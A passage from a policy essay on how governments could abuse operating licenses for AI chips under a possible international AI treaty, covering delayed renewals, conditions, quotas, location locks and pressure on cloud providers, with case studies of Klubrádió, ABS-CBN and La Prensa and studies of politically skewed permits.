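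Article 4B doesn't specify which traders should get licenses, on what grounds a government may refuse one, or whether a rejected trader can appeal. The treaty's limits on production and consumption apply to countries as a whole, so a government could meet them even if it gave every import license to one politically connected trader. A rejected trader would have to rely on domestic law or trade agreements.

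This omission is understandable, because the effect on the ozone layer is the same whichever company imports the permitted amount of refrigerant. The drafters could protect the ozone layer without regulating competition between importers. The drafters of an AI treaty might reason in the same way, because idle chips can't be used to build a superintelligence, whether they belong to a newspaper that supports the government or one that opposes it.

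The comparison is weaker on consequences. A company without an import license may be able to buy from a competitor that has one, but a company without an operating license loses the use of equipment it already owns. It could try to rent computing power instead, but cloud providers would need licenses too, and might not want to anger the office that issues them. A government could also control what people read more easily by denying computing power than by denying refrigerant. A treaty that copied Article 4B almost word for word could therefore give national authorities a much more dangerous power than Article 4B does.

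### Why states keep implementation at home

States seldom agree to give all these decisions to an international body, partly for practical reasons. A treaty binds governments, but companies usually have duties only once national law imposes them. Scher and colleagues point out that Congress passed an act in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to American firms, and amended the Clean Air Act after the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol. States also assign radio frequencies to their own broadcasters under internationally agreed rules.

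National authorities are also better at finding small clusters. Intelligence agencies can probably locate a data center with 10,000 H100s from abroad by its size and power use, but a cluster of 50 looks like any other server room. Finding it requires demanding sales records, interviewing technicians and perhaps searching the premises, which domestic police can do without causing a diplomatic dispute. The smaller the clusters a treaty covers, the more it depends on the host government. This is a problem for a newspaper, because its cluster is likely to be small and would therefore be policed mainly by its own government.

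Militaries and intelligence agencies have computers that they don't want foreigners to examine. The MIRI draft therefore allows different verification methods for different facilities, with less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues admit that this could hurt the agreement if parties see it as unfair. They describe their overall structure as centralizing only the functions that need it and taking as little autonomy as possible from each party.

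Leaving licensing to national authorities makes the treaty easier to sign, but a rule on equal treatment would make it harder. To enforce the rule, outsiders would have to ask a government why it had refused a particular company and judge whether the answer was honest. A government that dislikes having foreign inspectors in its data centers would probably object even more to outside review of its licensing decisions.

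## How a government could use chip licenses against firms, media and regions

A host government that doesn't have to explain its licensing decisions could deprive a company of computing power without refusing it a license. It could delay the license, attach conditions to it, or let it expire at a bad time for the company. These methods differ in what officials need to carry them out and in how much evidence they leave. No government yet issues operating licenses for AI chips, so the methods are hypothetical there, but governments have used similar ones with broadcasting licenses and newsprint.

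### Refusal, conditions, quotas and pretexts

To refuse a company openly, the licensing authority needs device-specific licenses, so that it can leave out that company's chips, and a rule to cite. The ban on "disallowed actors" in Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal would suffice, because the proposal leaves the term undefined. The company gets a dated letter giving the reason, which it can publish or show to a judge. A government that wants to avoid attention would therefore seldom refuse openly, but one that wants to frighten other publishers might.

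A government could also attach conditions to a license, which would draw less attention than denying one. Petrie suggests that future licenses could allow a chip to run only approved workloads or one specific model. A safety regulator might want this for a data center that serves a single vetted model. But a newsroom with such a license would need the government's approval every time it changed its translation software, and the government could delay that approval.

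The ministry could also demand information. Aarne and Petrie point out that the user of a FlexHEG chip always knows what the chip is reporting and can decline an illegal demand. But that right protects users less if they can lose their license for refusing a legally required check, as they can in CNAS's design. Because a host government writes its own laws, it could require the newsroom to reveal which documents its chips were searching.

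Such conditions would be in writing, but they could be the same for everyone, so a judge who read them would find no mention of newspapers. For example, a rule requiring every operator to employ a certified security officer would cost a cloud company with 50,000 chips very little per chip, but the officer's salary might exceed the electricity bill of a newsroom with 24 chips.

A government can divide a computing quota unequally only if the country as a whole has a limit. Aarne and Petrie discuss capping each country's total data-center compute to keep rival states in balance, and each government would have to decide how to divide its country's cap among chip owners. Suppose a treaty allows a country 100,000 chips when it already has 120,000. If the government cuts everyone equally, each owner loses a sixth of their chips. If it exempts friendly companies that own 80,000 chips, the owners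 of the other 40,000 lose half of theirs. Either way, the country runs 100,000 chips and complies with the treaty.

Favoritism of this kind is hard to prove, because the shortage is real and some applicants would go without even under fair allocation. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, present allocation as one legitimate use of control over computing power, for example to give more of it to academics, start-ups or medical research. A minister could easily use the same argument to justify favoring a friendly company's "national language model." Heim and colleagues also warn that centralized control would give officials more opportunities for corruption.

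A pretextual finding of non-compliance most resembles real enforcement. Officials need an allegation and, preferably, some evidence, which the chips might supply. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how regulators could estimate a chip's location by timing its exchanges with a server. If the exchanges suddenly take longer, someone may have moved the chip, but IAPS notes that a change in the data center's network connections can have the same effect. A government with influence over the telephone company could have a newsroom's traffic rerouted and then cite the slower replies as grounds for suspicion.

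IAPS suggests that regulators could restrict some functions of a chip in a suspicious location until the owner shows that its activity is legitimate. This seems reasonable for smuggled chips, but it puts the burden of proof on the owner, whose chips stay restricted while officials consider the explanation.

The ministry would be safer citing a real violation than a false one, because it has to name the violation and outside engineers can test the claim. If half the operators in the country have missed a deadline for declaring their chips, officials can punish only the ones they dislike, and every finding will be accurate. To show abuse, the newspaper would have to prove that other companies also missed the deadline and kept their licenses, and the proof would be in the ministry's files on those companies.

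### How delay works without a refusal

A government can harm a firm by delaying its license renewals, without accusing it of anything. Suppose licenses last 30 days and operators can apply to renew them 10 days before they expire. The ministry answers a favored firm in 2 days, so that firm's chips keep running. It answers a disfavored firm in 20 days. That firm applies on day 20, its license expires on day 30, and its new one arrives on day 40, when the cycle begins again. The firm cannot use its chips for 10 of every 40 days, so it loses 25 percent of its computing time.

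The ministry has approved every application from both firms. If it published its approval rates, both would stand at 100 percent.

| Days the ministry takes to answer | Days dark in each cycle | Length of cycle in days | Share of time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 30 | 0% |
| 10 | 0 | 30 | 0% |
| 15 | 5 | 35 | 14% |
| 20 | 10 | 40 | 25% |
| 30 | 20 | 50 | 40% |

A firm that waits 10 days or less for an answer loses no computing time, while one that waits 15 days loses a seventh of it, so a small difference in waiting time can matter a great deal. Average waiting times can also hide part of the damage. Suppose the ministry alternates between answering in 5 days and answering in 35. The average wait is 20 days, but the firm is without computing power for 25 of every 85 days, or 29 percent, because the early answers do not make up for the late ones.

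With shorter licenses, a shorter delay does the same harm. A firm loses a quarter of its computing time if each gap between licenses is a third as long as a license. For 30-day licenses the gap is 10 days, which somebody might notice. For three-day licenses it is one day, which an official could blame on server maintenance.

A firm whose chips count operations could reduce the harm by halving their speed on the day it applied. Its last 10 days' worth of computation would then cover the 20-day wait, and its chips would never stop, but it would still do a quarter less work than the favored firm. For a company that sells computing power, a slower service might be better than one that stops for 10 days at a time, but customers would probably leave in either case.

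A firm can show that officials delayed its license unfairly only by comparing the time between its application and the decision with the same period for other firms. The disfavored firm knows how long it waited but not how long its rivals did. Even a legal deadline may not prevent the delay if an official can restart the review period by asking for another document.

### Expiry before an election

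A government can time a license delay to cover one particular week. Suppose the country votes on June 14. The ministry issues a newspaper's 30-day license on May 11, so it expires on June 10. The newspaper can't apply for a new one until May 31, and if the ministry takes 20 days to issue it, the newspaper can't use its chips from June 10 to June 20, which covers the end of the campaign, the vote and the count. The ministry issues the rival paper's 30-day license on May 25, so that paper can use its chips until June 24.

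To do this, officials have to plan a few weeks ahead and control either the date of issue or the length of the license. If they answer promptly for the rest of the year, the newspaper loses 10 days out of 365, or less than 3 percent, which would hardly show in an annual audit.

The only unusual evidence is an expiry date that officials set before the last month of the campaign. Even this might look like chance, because operators often do better when their expiry dates are spread over the month, so some licenses will expire in election week whatever anyone intends. To show that the date was deliberate, an investigator would have to find the instruction or compare several elections.

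### Firms that own chips and media that rent them

How well these methods work depends on who owns the chips. If a manufacturer owns a few hundred and its founder finances an opposition party, the ministry can use licensing against the company directly. CNAS says that controls built into chips would need some way to track who owns them, and IAPS describes a registry that might list each chip's serial number, buyer and location. The ministry could use these records to find the company's chips. Ansari warns that corrupt or oppressive policymakers could misuse chip registries.

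The motive may be commercial instead of political. In *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, Vipra argues that effective controls would let governments shut down any computing they find inconvenient, including ordinary business in a state that favors certain corporations. Such a government could hurt a manufacturer without closing it down. If it delays the company's licenses by 20 days, a competitor it favors may win the next contract. The manufacturer could sell the chips it owns, but the buyer would need licenses too, so the government would influence who could buy them and probably the price.

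News organizations are more likely to rent computing power than to own chips. When they rent, the cloud provider holds the licenses, and a ministry that stopped the provider's chips would cut off all its customers. It would be easier to press the provider to drop a single news organization.

A provider would have good reason to give in. Suppose it rents out 50,000 chips, all at the same price, and the newspaper uses 40 of them. One day without licenses would cost the provider as much revenue as the newspaper brings in over 1,250 days, or nearly three and a half years. The ministry wouldn't have to withhold any licenses, because an official could mention at a meeting that renewals were coming up and that the ministry had concerns about one of the provider's customers.

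The provider can then suspend the newspaper's account by ordinary means. Ansari considers this kind of control deployable today. Ansari also describes proposed identity checks that would require providers to record their customers' owners, key staff and stated purpose. Heim and colleagues would limit such checks to direct buyers of large amounts of computing power, which would exempt most newsrooms. But a provider could still easily identify a newspaper among its customers because it bills the newspaper every month.

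If a ministry threatens a cloud provider's chip license to make it drop a newspaper, the newspaper receives a notice from the provider, perhaps citing its terms of service. Any complaint will be about a contract, and the ministry may have left no written record. This is probably the hardest form of selective denial to prove. Licenses also matter least here, because governments can already threaten cloud providers with tax audits or building inspections.

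Ansari points out that customers who rent computing power can also move to providers in less regulated jurisdictions. A newspaper can do this without shipping any hardware, but it would have to trust a foreign company with its leaked documents, and its government might block the connection.

Some work doesn't need a data center. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, notes that people can run compressed AI models on consumer hardware with free tools such as Ollama and LM Studio. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* defends built-in controls by arguing that they would be of limited use for controlling ordinary political activity, since they would apply to powerful chips in data centers and not to personal devices. This argument is persuasive for an activist with a laptop or a newsroom that transcribes a few interviews a week, but less so for a publisher that searches millions of leaked pages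 or translates its articles for a large audience as they appear.

### Regions and location locks

A government can leave a region without chips by never approving a data center there. Under the MIRI draft, the host government would choose the facilities, and officials could cite a weak power grid or distance from an airport as a pretext for building elsewhere. This would mainly hurt local companies that need their machines nearby, because others in the region could still rent distant chips over the internet. To block remote access too, the government would have to cut the region's internet connection, as some governments have done for other reasons.

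A location lock can stop chips that are already in the region. Each chip contacts an approved server, called a landmark, and measures how long the signed reply takes. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a fast reply proves that the landmark is close. If no reply comes in time, the chip stops or runs with restrictions.

The LessWrong post *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* gives an example with a round-trip limit of 6 milliseconds. If the network takes 0.03 milliseconds per kilometer, the message can travel 200 kilometers, so the landmark must be within 100 kilometers of the chip. With the same limit on a perfectly direct fiber line, the landmark could be up to 600 kilometers away. IAPS puts the precision of such methods at 10 to 1,000 kilometers.

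The timing check already works on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. IAPS thinks a software version would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. A lock would also need a reliable way to make the chip stop when the check fails, and IAPS leaves the design of that step to others. It cites inkjet printers as a precedent, since they commonly reject cartridges from another region.

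A government could cut off a rebellious province by switching off the landmarks there. It wouldn't need to know who owned which chips, but it would stop every chip that relied on those landmarks, including the ones in hospitals and its own tax offices. Aarne and Petrie see this lack of selectivity as an advantage of location locks over device-specific licenses, because the landmarks' owner has some discretion over places but can't discriminate among devices.

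That protection depends on how many owners share a location. Petrie and colleagues note that the measurement can be very precise when the landmark is very close to the chip. If a ministry set the time limit so low that a chip could meet it only with a landmark in the same building, every data center would need its own landmark. Switching off the one in the opposition donor's building would then have the same effect as refusing the donor a license.

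If chips' messages identified them, a landmark could also discriminate among chips in the same place by answering some and ignoring others. Petrie and colleagues therefore suggest that chips send their messages anonymously, but they concede that the authority might get around this by answering only chips that identify themselves. Giving chips no way to identify themselves during the check would help, but whoever runs the network that carries the messages can often tell which building they came from.

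Security research may also make anonymity harder to keep. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel worry that someone with physical access to a chip could extract the secret key it uses to prove its identity. They propose recognizing each chip by the peculiarities of its hardware instead, and their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests. This would help catch a smuggler passing off one chip as another, but if the landmark needed the fingerprint for every check, every check would reveal the chip's identity.

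Petrie and colleagues also propose that chips accept landmarks run by several different states, so that no single state could stop a chip by manipulating its own landmarks. If a landmark has to be within 100 kilometers of the chip, most of those that could serve a large country would have to be on its own territory, where the government can cut their power whoever owns them. With a limit of 600 kilometers, a neighboring state's landmark could keep chips in a border province running. But the location check would then be too imprecise to show which side of the border a chip was on, and export-control officials want location checks largely for that purpose. The remedy might work best in a small country with several neighbors, provided the government didn't block the traffic.

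### What licenses would add to the powers a state already has

It isn't obvious that chip licenses would make a hostile government much more dangerous. Police can already raid a newsroom and seize its servers, a state utility can disconnect its electricity, and tax inspectors can freeze its bank accounts.

Chip licenses would make some kinds of repression easier. A raid takes officers, vans and, in many countries, a warrant, and people can photograph it. A tax case can occupy accountants and lawyers for months. By contrast, one official can let a license lapse, using a system the state built to comply with a treaty. Petrie and colleagues write that those who set the rules built into chips could "very cheaply exert great power" over how people use them, and the same is true of those who issue the licenses. Effort and public outcry limit how often a government acts, so one that could survive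 the outcry over two raids a year might be able to delay 50 licenses.

Licenses are also more precise than most alternatives. Cutting the power to a shared data center affects every tenant, and generators may keep it running, but device-specific licenses let the ministry stop 24 chips in a hall of 10,000. The ministry can also restore those chips as soon as the newspaper drops a story, then threaten to disable them again at the next renewal. This makes licenses more useful for bargaining than a raid, which is harder to undo.

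Chip licenses give a government only a limited advantage in speed. Police can seize servers in a morning, while a 30-day license may have weeks to run. Licenses are faster than a tax case, and faster than raids when a government wants to stop many sites at once. If the licenses of 500 data centers expire on the same date, a ministry can shut them all down that day by refusing to renew them, while few police forces could raid 500 buildings in a day.

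The larger gain for the government is probably deniability. A newspaper raided by police can name the force responsible, but if its chip license is late, it can't tell from the delay alone whether an official is acting against it.

Vipra worries most about function creep, in which officials extend a rule or technology beyond its original purpose. Vipra's example is facial recognition, which police may introduce to find missing children and soon use for mass surveillance. The same could happen to chip licenses. A ministry might begin by licensing large training runs, then add smaller clusters because rogue developers have moved to them, and later require operators to show that they are "responsible." Each step could have a plausible safety reason, and the staff, registry and signing key would already be in place.

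Gomes overstates the case by treating Vipra's essay as evidence that this outcome is likely rather than speculative. Vipra offers an argument and an analogy with policing, but no chip licenses exist yet, so none could have expanded beyond its original purpose. Vipra is also concerned mostly with American control over the rest of the world, though the argument also applies to domestic licensing, where the government has more reason to care what a particular newspaper prints.

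Castro (2024), in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, expects both American and foreign users to fear that Washington could shut down their computing clusters unilaterally. Castro notes that American officials have worried about China remotely disabling cars on American roads and cranes in American ports, which shows that governments take remote disabling seriously. But remote access would give China a power it otherwise lacks in American ports, because it has no police there, whereas a government that disables chips at home usually has other ways to shut down the same site.

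The main counterargument is that a government willing to abuse licenses is probably willing to abuse its other powers, and may have controlled hostile newspapers effectively before AI chips existed. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* argues that chip controls would not be qualitatively different from what a motivated government could do with simpler methods. For example, the government could allow only licensed cloud providers to buy powerful chips and require them to monitor and control their customers. This policy needs no special hardware and would give the government much the same hold over a newspaper.

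Aarne and Petrie add that governments are unlikely to adopt anything like FlexHEG unless they believe AI is about as dangerous as nuclear technology. If they believe this, they will probably impose some oversight even without chip controls. The realistic alternative would then be inspectors, reporting duties and tight restrictions on who may buy chips, all of which officials can abuse too. Hardware controls might be more transparent than these measures and involve more countries.

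This argument works well for rules that apply automatically to every chip, but less well for licenses. The interim report says its mechanisms would not let governments interfere with chips on an "arbitrary, ad hoc basis." That assurance does not cover the device-specific licenses in Aarne and Petrie's later report, which matter most for selective denial. Even if licenses are no different in kind from older methods, they could be much easier to use, and governments would then use them more often.

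Chip licenses would not make the same difference everywhere. Abuse is most likely where legal protections are weak, as Gomes fears, but licenses may matter less there. A dictatorship that can already jail an editor without explanation gains little from a deniable way to slow down the editor's computers. It might still use licenses for convenience, but the newspaper would be hardly worse off than before.

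Licenses would probably add more to a government's power in countries with working courts. Police there usually need a judge's permission to seize servers, and tax inspectors have to defend their assessments. If a ministry doesn't act on an application for an operating license, there may be no decision for a judge to review. An official could therefore use delay to deny an organization computing power when the law would otherwise prevent it. Fewer officials in such countries would want to do this, and a court that could obtain the ministry's records might stop those who tried.

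The danger may be greatest in hybrid regimes, where the government holds real elections and tolerates some critical media but bends the rules to stay in power. Such a government has a motive to weaken its critics and a reason to hide this, because judges, voters and foreign lenders still matter to it. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of AI systems that can support repression, treats authoritarianism partly as a set of practices that can occur under any type of government. It lists purely symbolic safeguards and the erosion of accountability among the features of authoritarianism. It also finds that fragmented systems escape oversight because nobody runs them centrally. Chip licensing could be fragmented in this way if a ministry approved applications, a separate keyholder signed the licenses and a cloud provider closed accounts. Each could then blame the others.

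This ranking of countries is an inference from what different governments can already do and what they need to hide. Nobody has measured the effect of chip licenses in any of them. The inference would be wrong if hybrid regimes were content with the tools they have, or if courts began to treat a late license as a refusal.

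## Evidence from broadcasting, newsprint and trade licenses

Governments have long controlled permits that businesses can't do without. A radio station needs a frequency, a newspaper needs customs clearance for imported paper, and a manufacturer may need a license to import materials. Officials' past use of these permits is a rough guide to how they would use chip licenses.

### The treaty rule on radio licenses

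Radio is the closest parallel to AI chip licensing because a treaty already requires governments to license transmitting stations. The Radio Regulations are binding rules of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates the use of radio frequencies. A Dutch government database lists the version in force as *Radioreglement 1979* (2023). Article 18 prohibits private people and companies from operating a transmitting station without a license issued "by or on behalf of the government" of the country responsible for the station.

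The rule has a sound technical purpose. Two transmitters on the same frequency can interfere with each other, even across a border, so each government must be responsible for its own stations. The preamble calls for equitable access to frequencies, but only for countries. Article 18 specifies some of what a license must contain, such as a ban on intercepting other people's messages, but it sets no grounds for refusing a license and no deadline for deciding on one.

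The regulations also contain a long procedure for one government to complain to another about interference. This procedure does not help a station that its own government has taken off the air, because such a station causes no interference.

Article 18 provides a remedy for licensing delays, but only for ships and aircraft, not for broadcasters on land. If a newly registered ship is likely to wait for its radio license, the country it is about to sail from can issue a temporary certificate, valid for the voyage or for three months, whichever is shorter. The drafters evidently saw that a late license could strand a ship.

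Like the Montreal Protocol's licensing rule, Article 18 of the ITU Radio Regulations leaves the treatment of applicants entirely to each government. Not everything governments do with radio licenses results from the treaty, since a government that wanted to control broadcasting would license it even without the treaty.

### Klubrádió: a true violation and a late judgment

Klubrádió, a commercial news and talk station in Budapest, went on the air in 1999. In 2014 it signed a seven-year contract with Hungary's Media Council for the frequency 92.9 MHz, with a possible five-year renewal. The station often gave airtime to opponents of Viktor Orbán, then the prime minister. The council was supposed to be independent, but its members were chosen through parliament and critics said it was stacked with Orbán loyalists, according to Courthouse News Service's *Top EU court blasts Hungary for unlawfully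 silencing independent radio station* (2026).

The council refused to renew Klubrádió's license on September 8, 2020, saying that the station had repeatedly broken the rules. Klubrádió had failed to file monthly data on its quotas, the minimum shares of European and Hungarian works that a station must play. *Rejection of Klubrádió’s frequency license renewal application ruled unlawful* (Sorbán, 2026) also mentions a network connection that the station set up without permission in 2014. Klubrádió had already paid fines for the missing data, but Hungarian media law ruled out renewal after any repeated infringement, however minor, and the supreme court later stressed that the council had no discretion.

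The Media Council therefore had a real violation to cite, and it could say that the law left it no choice.

Klubrádió could still bid for the frequency in a new tender. Before the contract expired in February 2021, the council said the station had every chance of winning and an advantage from its experience on the frequency, according to Daily News Hungary's *Media Council*. On March 10, 2021, the council declared the bid invalid, citing errors in the program schedule and the station's negative net worth over the previous five years. It closed the tender without a winner. Klubrádió was the only bidder, according to Debrecen Sun's *Budapest Municipal Court Rejects Klubrádió Appeal Over 92.9 MHz*, so the council can't have rejected it in favor of a better applicant.

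The law also barred Klubrádió from applying for a temporary license, so it left the FM band and continued online. Bea Bodrogi, a Hungarian media law expert, told Courthouse News Service that the station had reached a meaningful audience on the radio, in a country where pro-government operators held most nationwide frequencies.

The Budapest Municipal Court upheld the council's decision, Hungary's supreme court found the council's procedure lawful on September 28, 2021, and the Constitutional Court ruled in February 2022 that the loss of the frequency did not violate press freedom. The European Commission, which enforces EU law, announced on July 15, 2022 that it would take Hungary to the EU's Court of Justice, according to Agence Europe's *Commission refers Hungary’s refusal to renew Klubradio’s frequency to Court of Justice*. The court's advocate general, who advises the judges, did not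 side with the Commission until April 2025, as MLex reported in *Hungary illegally denied radio frequency's renewal, EU court opinion says* (2025).

On February 26, 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld most of the Commission's complaints. According to its summary, *Failure of a Member State to fulfil its obligations* (2026), a law that automatically denied renewal for minor, purely formal lapses was disproportionate, especially when the station had already been penalized and had corrected them. The Court also found that the errors in the program schedule were minor and that correcting them would not have changed the substance of the bid. The call for tenders had not mentioned net worth, so the council had applied a condition that bidders could not have known about.

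The judges also criticized the council's delays. It took far longer than the six weeks EU rules allowed to decide on the renewal, then started the tender too late to reach a decision before the contract expired. Finally, the judges held that Hungary had violated freedom of expression, since any measure restricting a broadcaster's access to frequencies can interfere with media freedom.

The court's summary contains no finding about the council's motive. The judges did not need one, because they could compare the punishment with the offense. This matters for chip licenses because applicants could seldom prove a motive. But the judges could make that comparison only because EU law already required the criteria for frequencies to be objective, transparent, non-discriminatory and proportionate. The Radio Regulations contain no such test for refusing a license.

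The court ruled against Hungary almost five and a half years after the refusal to renew Klubrádió's license. The renewal would have run from February 2021 to February 2026, so the ruling came in the month the disputed period ended, and Klubrádió had been off the FM band for all five years.

Klubrádió remained off the air after the judgment. Sorbán explains that the station can ask Hungarian courts for a retrial and claim damages, but doesn't automatically get the frequency back. Four months after the judgment, Arató reported on the station's own website that nothing had been done (*Brüsszel figyeli, hogyan tesz eleget a magyar kormány a Klubrádió ügyében*).

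In October 2026, after a change of government in Hungary, the council's chair, Gábor Polyák, apologized to Klubrádió and promised a tender it could enter. The head of the station's board thanked him but said the station was owed a frequency, not a chance to compete for one. The station argued that if it lost a fair tender, Hungary would have failed to carry out the judgment (Molnár 2026, *Polyák Gábor bocsánatot kért a Klubrádiótól*). Polyák disagreed and asked for the argument in writing.

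A new tender is a strange remedy for Klubrádió's wrongful exclusion from the last one, because the station might lose. But if the regulator gave Klubrádió a frequency without competition, it would be using the same kind of discretion that had harmed the station, and other broadcasters could fairly object.

In November the council was considering tenders for three Budapest frequencies, which *Három budapesti rádiós frekvenciára írnak ki pályázatot* (Szántó, 2026) described as a possible opening for Klubrádió. The first call could come early in 2027 and the winner could start broadcasting around the middle of that year, according to *Három fővárosi rádiós frekvenciát pályáztathat a közeljövőben a médiatanács* (Ancsy, 2026). Even if Klubrádió wins, it will have been off the FM band for more than six years.

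### ABS-CBN: an expired franchise

In the Philippines, a broadcaster needs a franchise from Congress. ABS-CBN, one of the country's biggest media companies, had a 25-year franchise that expired on May 4, 2020. It had first applied for a new one in 2014, according to Hirro, but Congress had not decided when the old one expired.

Officials at first seemed likely to let the network stay on the air. VERA Files' *FACT CHECK* (2020) traces their statements. In February 2020 the justice secretary argued that the network should be allowed to keep broadcasting while Congress considered its application, and the chair of the House franchise committee asked the regulator, the National Telecommunications Commission, to give it provisional authority. The Senate passed a resolution to the same effect on March 4. On March 10 the head of the commission assured the House committee that the commission would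 let the network continue, barring a "gross violation" of the rules.

On May 3 the solicitor general, who represents the government in court, warned the commissioners that they risked prosecution under the anti-graft law if they gave ABS-CBN provisional authority. Two days later the commissioners ordered the network off the air. They based the order on the lack of a valid franchise and cited no gross violation. The order covered the company and its regional affiliates, including 42 television and 23 radio stations, but not its cable news channel or its news website, which did not depend on the franchise.

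Duterte was openly hostile to ABS-CBN. In 2017 he threatened to block the renewal of its franchise, accusing the network of "swindling" for not airing campaign advertisements he had paid for in 2016. In December 2019 he promised to see to it that the network was "out." ABS-CBN later apologized for giving offense, and he accepted the apology. His office maintained that he had been neutral since then. *House panel rejects new franchise for ABS-CBN* (2020) reports that the office described the final vote as a decision by an independent legislature.

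The House committee rejected the franchise by 70 votes to 11 on July 10, 2020, after at least 75 hours of hearings. This killed the bills before the full House could vote on them. More than 11,000 people lost their jobs, according to VERA Files.

The committee's many reasons included the former chairman's dual citizenship, securities that allegedly favored foreign investors, tax avoidance and poor labor practices (Reportr, 2020). Some of these were legitimate subjects for legislators to investigate, but the evidence on them was mixed at best. A tax official testified that ABS-CBN paid its taxes regularly, including at least 15.3 billion pesos from 2016 to 2019. A labor official called the company fully compliant, although the labor department complained the next day that it had merely corrected violations inspectors had found.

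The same list includes inappropriate program content and meddling in politics. The group that drafted the resolution insisted that the application could not "be related to press freedom," which is hard to reconcile with those two items. A presidential spokesman defended the vote by saying that, because ABS-CBN's main business was entertainment, it would not frighten the media.

A year later, Cruz (2021), who works for ABS-CBN, reported in *The ironies* that the House had since approved 85 other franchises. The count shows that the House could approve franchises quickly when it wanted to, but not that the other applicants had similar records.

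The remaining remedies were political. Supporters could introduce a new bill or start a people's initiative, which would need signatures from 10 percent of registered voters, including 3 percent in every legislative district, and then a referendum. Meanwhile, the regulator could give the network's frequencies to someone else. In August 2026, *ABS-CBN strays further from return to profitability* (Rosales, 2026) reported that the company's losses for the first half of the year had doubled to 1.83 billion pesos. This was six years after the shutdown, so other causes may well have contributed to the losses.

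The events of May 5 are more relevant to chip licenses than the July vote. Congress had not yet refused anything when the network lost its stations. Its old permit had lapsed, and the regulator, under threat of prosecution, did not issue a temporary one. The threat gave even officials who wanted to be fair a personal reason not to be. Officials in a chip licensing authority would also be tempted to wait if they could go to prison for licensing a dangerous user but faced no penalty for delaying a harmless one.

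### La Prensa: paper and ink held at customs

The Nicaraguan newspaper La Prensa, one of Daniel Ortega's main critics, printed on imported paper. In 2018, after Ortega's government had violently put down mass protests, the customs authority stopped releasing the newspaper's shipments of paper, ink and other printing supplies. The authority gave no public legal ground for the hold, and it could keep the shipments indefinitely without banning the newspaper.

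La Prensa rationed its remaining supplies and published fewer pages. In January 2019 it protested with an almost blank front page. A second daily, El Nuevo Diario, closed in September 2019, citing economic, technical and logistical difficulties. Customs released La Prensa's supplies in February 2020, after holding them for about 75 weeks, and the newspaper said the Vatican's ambassador had helped.

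La Prensa stopped printing in August 2021, announcing that it had again run out of paper because customs was withholding its imports. The next day, police raided its offices in an investigation into alleged customs fraud and money laundering, and arrested its general manager. The newspaper continued online.

Of the three cases, La Prensa's is the closest to a ministry not renewing a chip license. A newsroom could ration its remaining computation much as La Prensa rationed paper. The raid also supports the argument that a government willing to abuse permits has other means of coercion. But Ortega's government relied on customs for almost three years before the police raid, which suggests it found the quieter method useful.

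### Studies of many applicants

To establish how much politics affects permits in general, researchers need records of many applicants, including little-known ones, and not just stories about well-known broadcasters and newspapers. Three studies of trade permits and political lists come close to meeting that standard.

*Corrupt Protection for Sale to Firms* (Mobarak and Purbasari, 2006) studied manufacturers in Indonesia under Suharto, who ruled until 1998. The government could protect a favored manufacturer by giving it a license to import materials that its competitors could not easily get. The study identified politically connected firms by their share prices. When news broke that Suharto was ill, shares in some companies fell much more than others, presumably because investors thought those companies would be worth less without him. Connected firms were more likely to hold import licenses.

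This way of measuring connections avoids relying on gossip about personal ties, but it is only as accurate as investors' knowledge of them. Investors might also have marked down a company because they expected its whole industry to suffer if Suharto died, so a fall in its share price suggests a connection but doesn't prove one.

Indonesia under Suharto was a dictatorship known for corruption, but *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, by Fotak, Lee, Megginson and Salas, examines the United States, which has independent courts and a competitive press. In 2018 the United States imposed tariffs on many Chinese goods and let companies apply for exemptions. Officials were supposed to consider factors such as whether the product was available outside China. The study compared the outcomes of about 7,000 applications from listed companies, of which roughly 15 percent succeeded, with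 the companies' political donations.

Companies that had donated more to Republicans, whose party held the presidency, were more likely to win approval. The average chance of approval was 15 percent. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical difference between companies) in donations to Republicans was associated with a rise of about 4 percentage points, to about 19 percent. The same increase in donations to Democrats was associated with a fall of a little over 3 points, to about 12 percent.

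The opposite results for the two parties' donors are difficult to explain without politics. Companies that donate may also hire better lawyers and write better applications, but that should have helped the Democrats' donors too, and they did worse than average. Donors to the two parties may still have differed in other ways, such as the products they imported, and no study of this kind can rule out every such difference.

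Discrimination of this size is hard to prove from a single case. About 85 percent of applications failed, so a Democratic donor that was refused had no particular reason to suspect politics. The pattern appeared only when researchers compared thousands of decisions, which they could do because the US government published the applications and the results. If a chip licensing authority kept its decisions secret, it could favor its friends to the same extent and no one outside would know.

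The third study concerns Venezuelans who signed petitions in 2003 and 2004 for a referendum on removing President Hugo Chávez, which the constitution allowed. The government obtained the signatures, and a database showing which voters had signed circulated through the bureaucracy. Hsieh, Miguel, Ortega and Rodríguez (2011), in *The Price of Political Opposition*, matched this database to respondents to a national household survey. They could then compare how signers and other voters fared before and after the database came out.

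After the release, people listed as Chávez's opponents lost about 5 percent of their earnings relative to others, and their employment rate fell by 1.3 percentage points. Comparing the same groups before and after the release accounts for lasting differences between them, such as any initial gap in wealth or education. It would not account for another event in 2004 that hit opposition supporters harder.

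The case involved no permits, and many of the losses may have come from decisions about jobs rather than licenses. The study is still relevant because the authorities had to record the signatures to check that the petition was valid, and this gave officials a list of the president's opponents. A chip registry would be less sensitive by itself, but officials could combine it with a list of donors or publishers.

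The American and Venezuelan effects are averages, and a loss of 5 percent of income or 4 points of probability is far milder than what happened to Klubrádió. This is probably because most of the signers and importers studied were of no special interest to a president. Officials could produce a small average by putting slight pressure on everybody, or by ignoring most people and ruining a few.

### How chip licenses differ

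A government would have to renew chip licenses much more often than radio licenses. The Hungarian station Klubrádió's contract came up for renewal once in seven years. A monthly chip license would come up 84 times in the same period, and an official with a grudge could refuse it each time. An official could also apply a little pressure and later lift it, whereas Hungary's Media Council could only grant a frequency for five years or refuse it.

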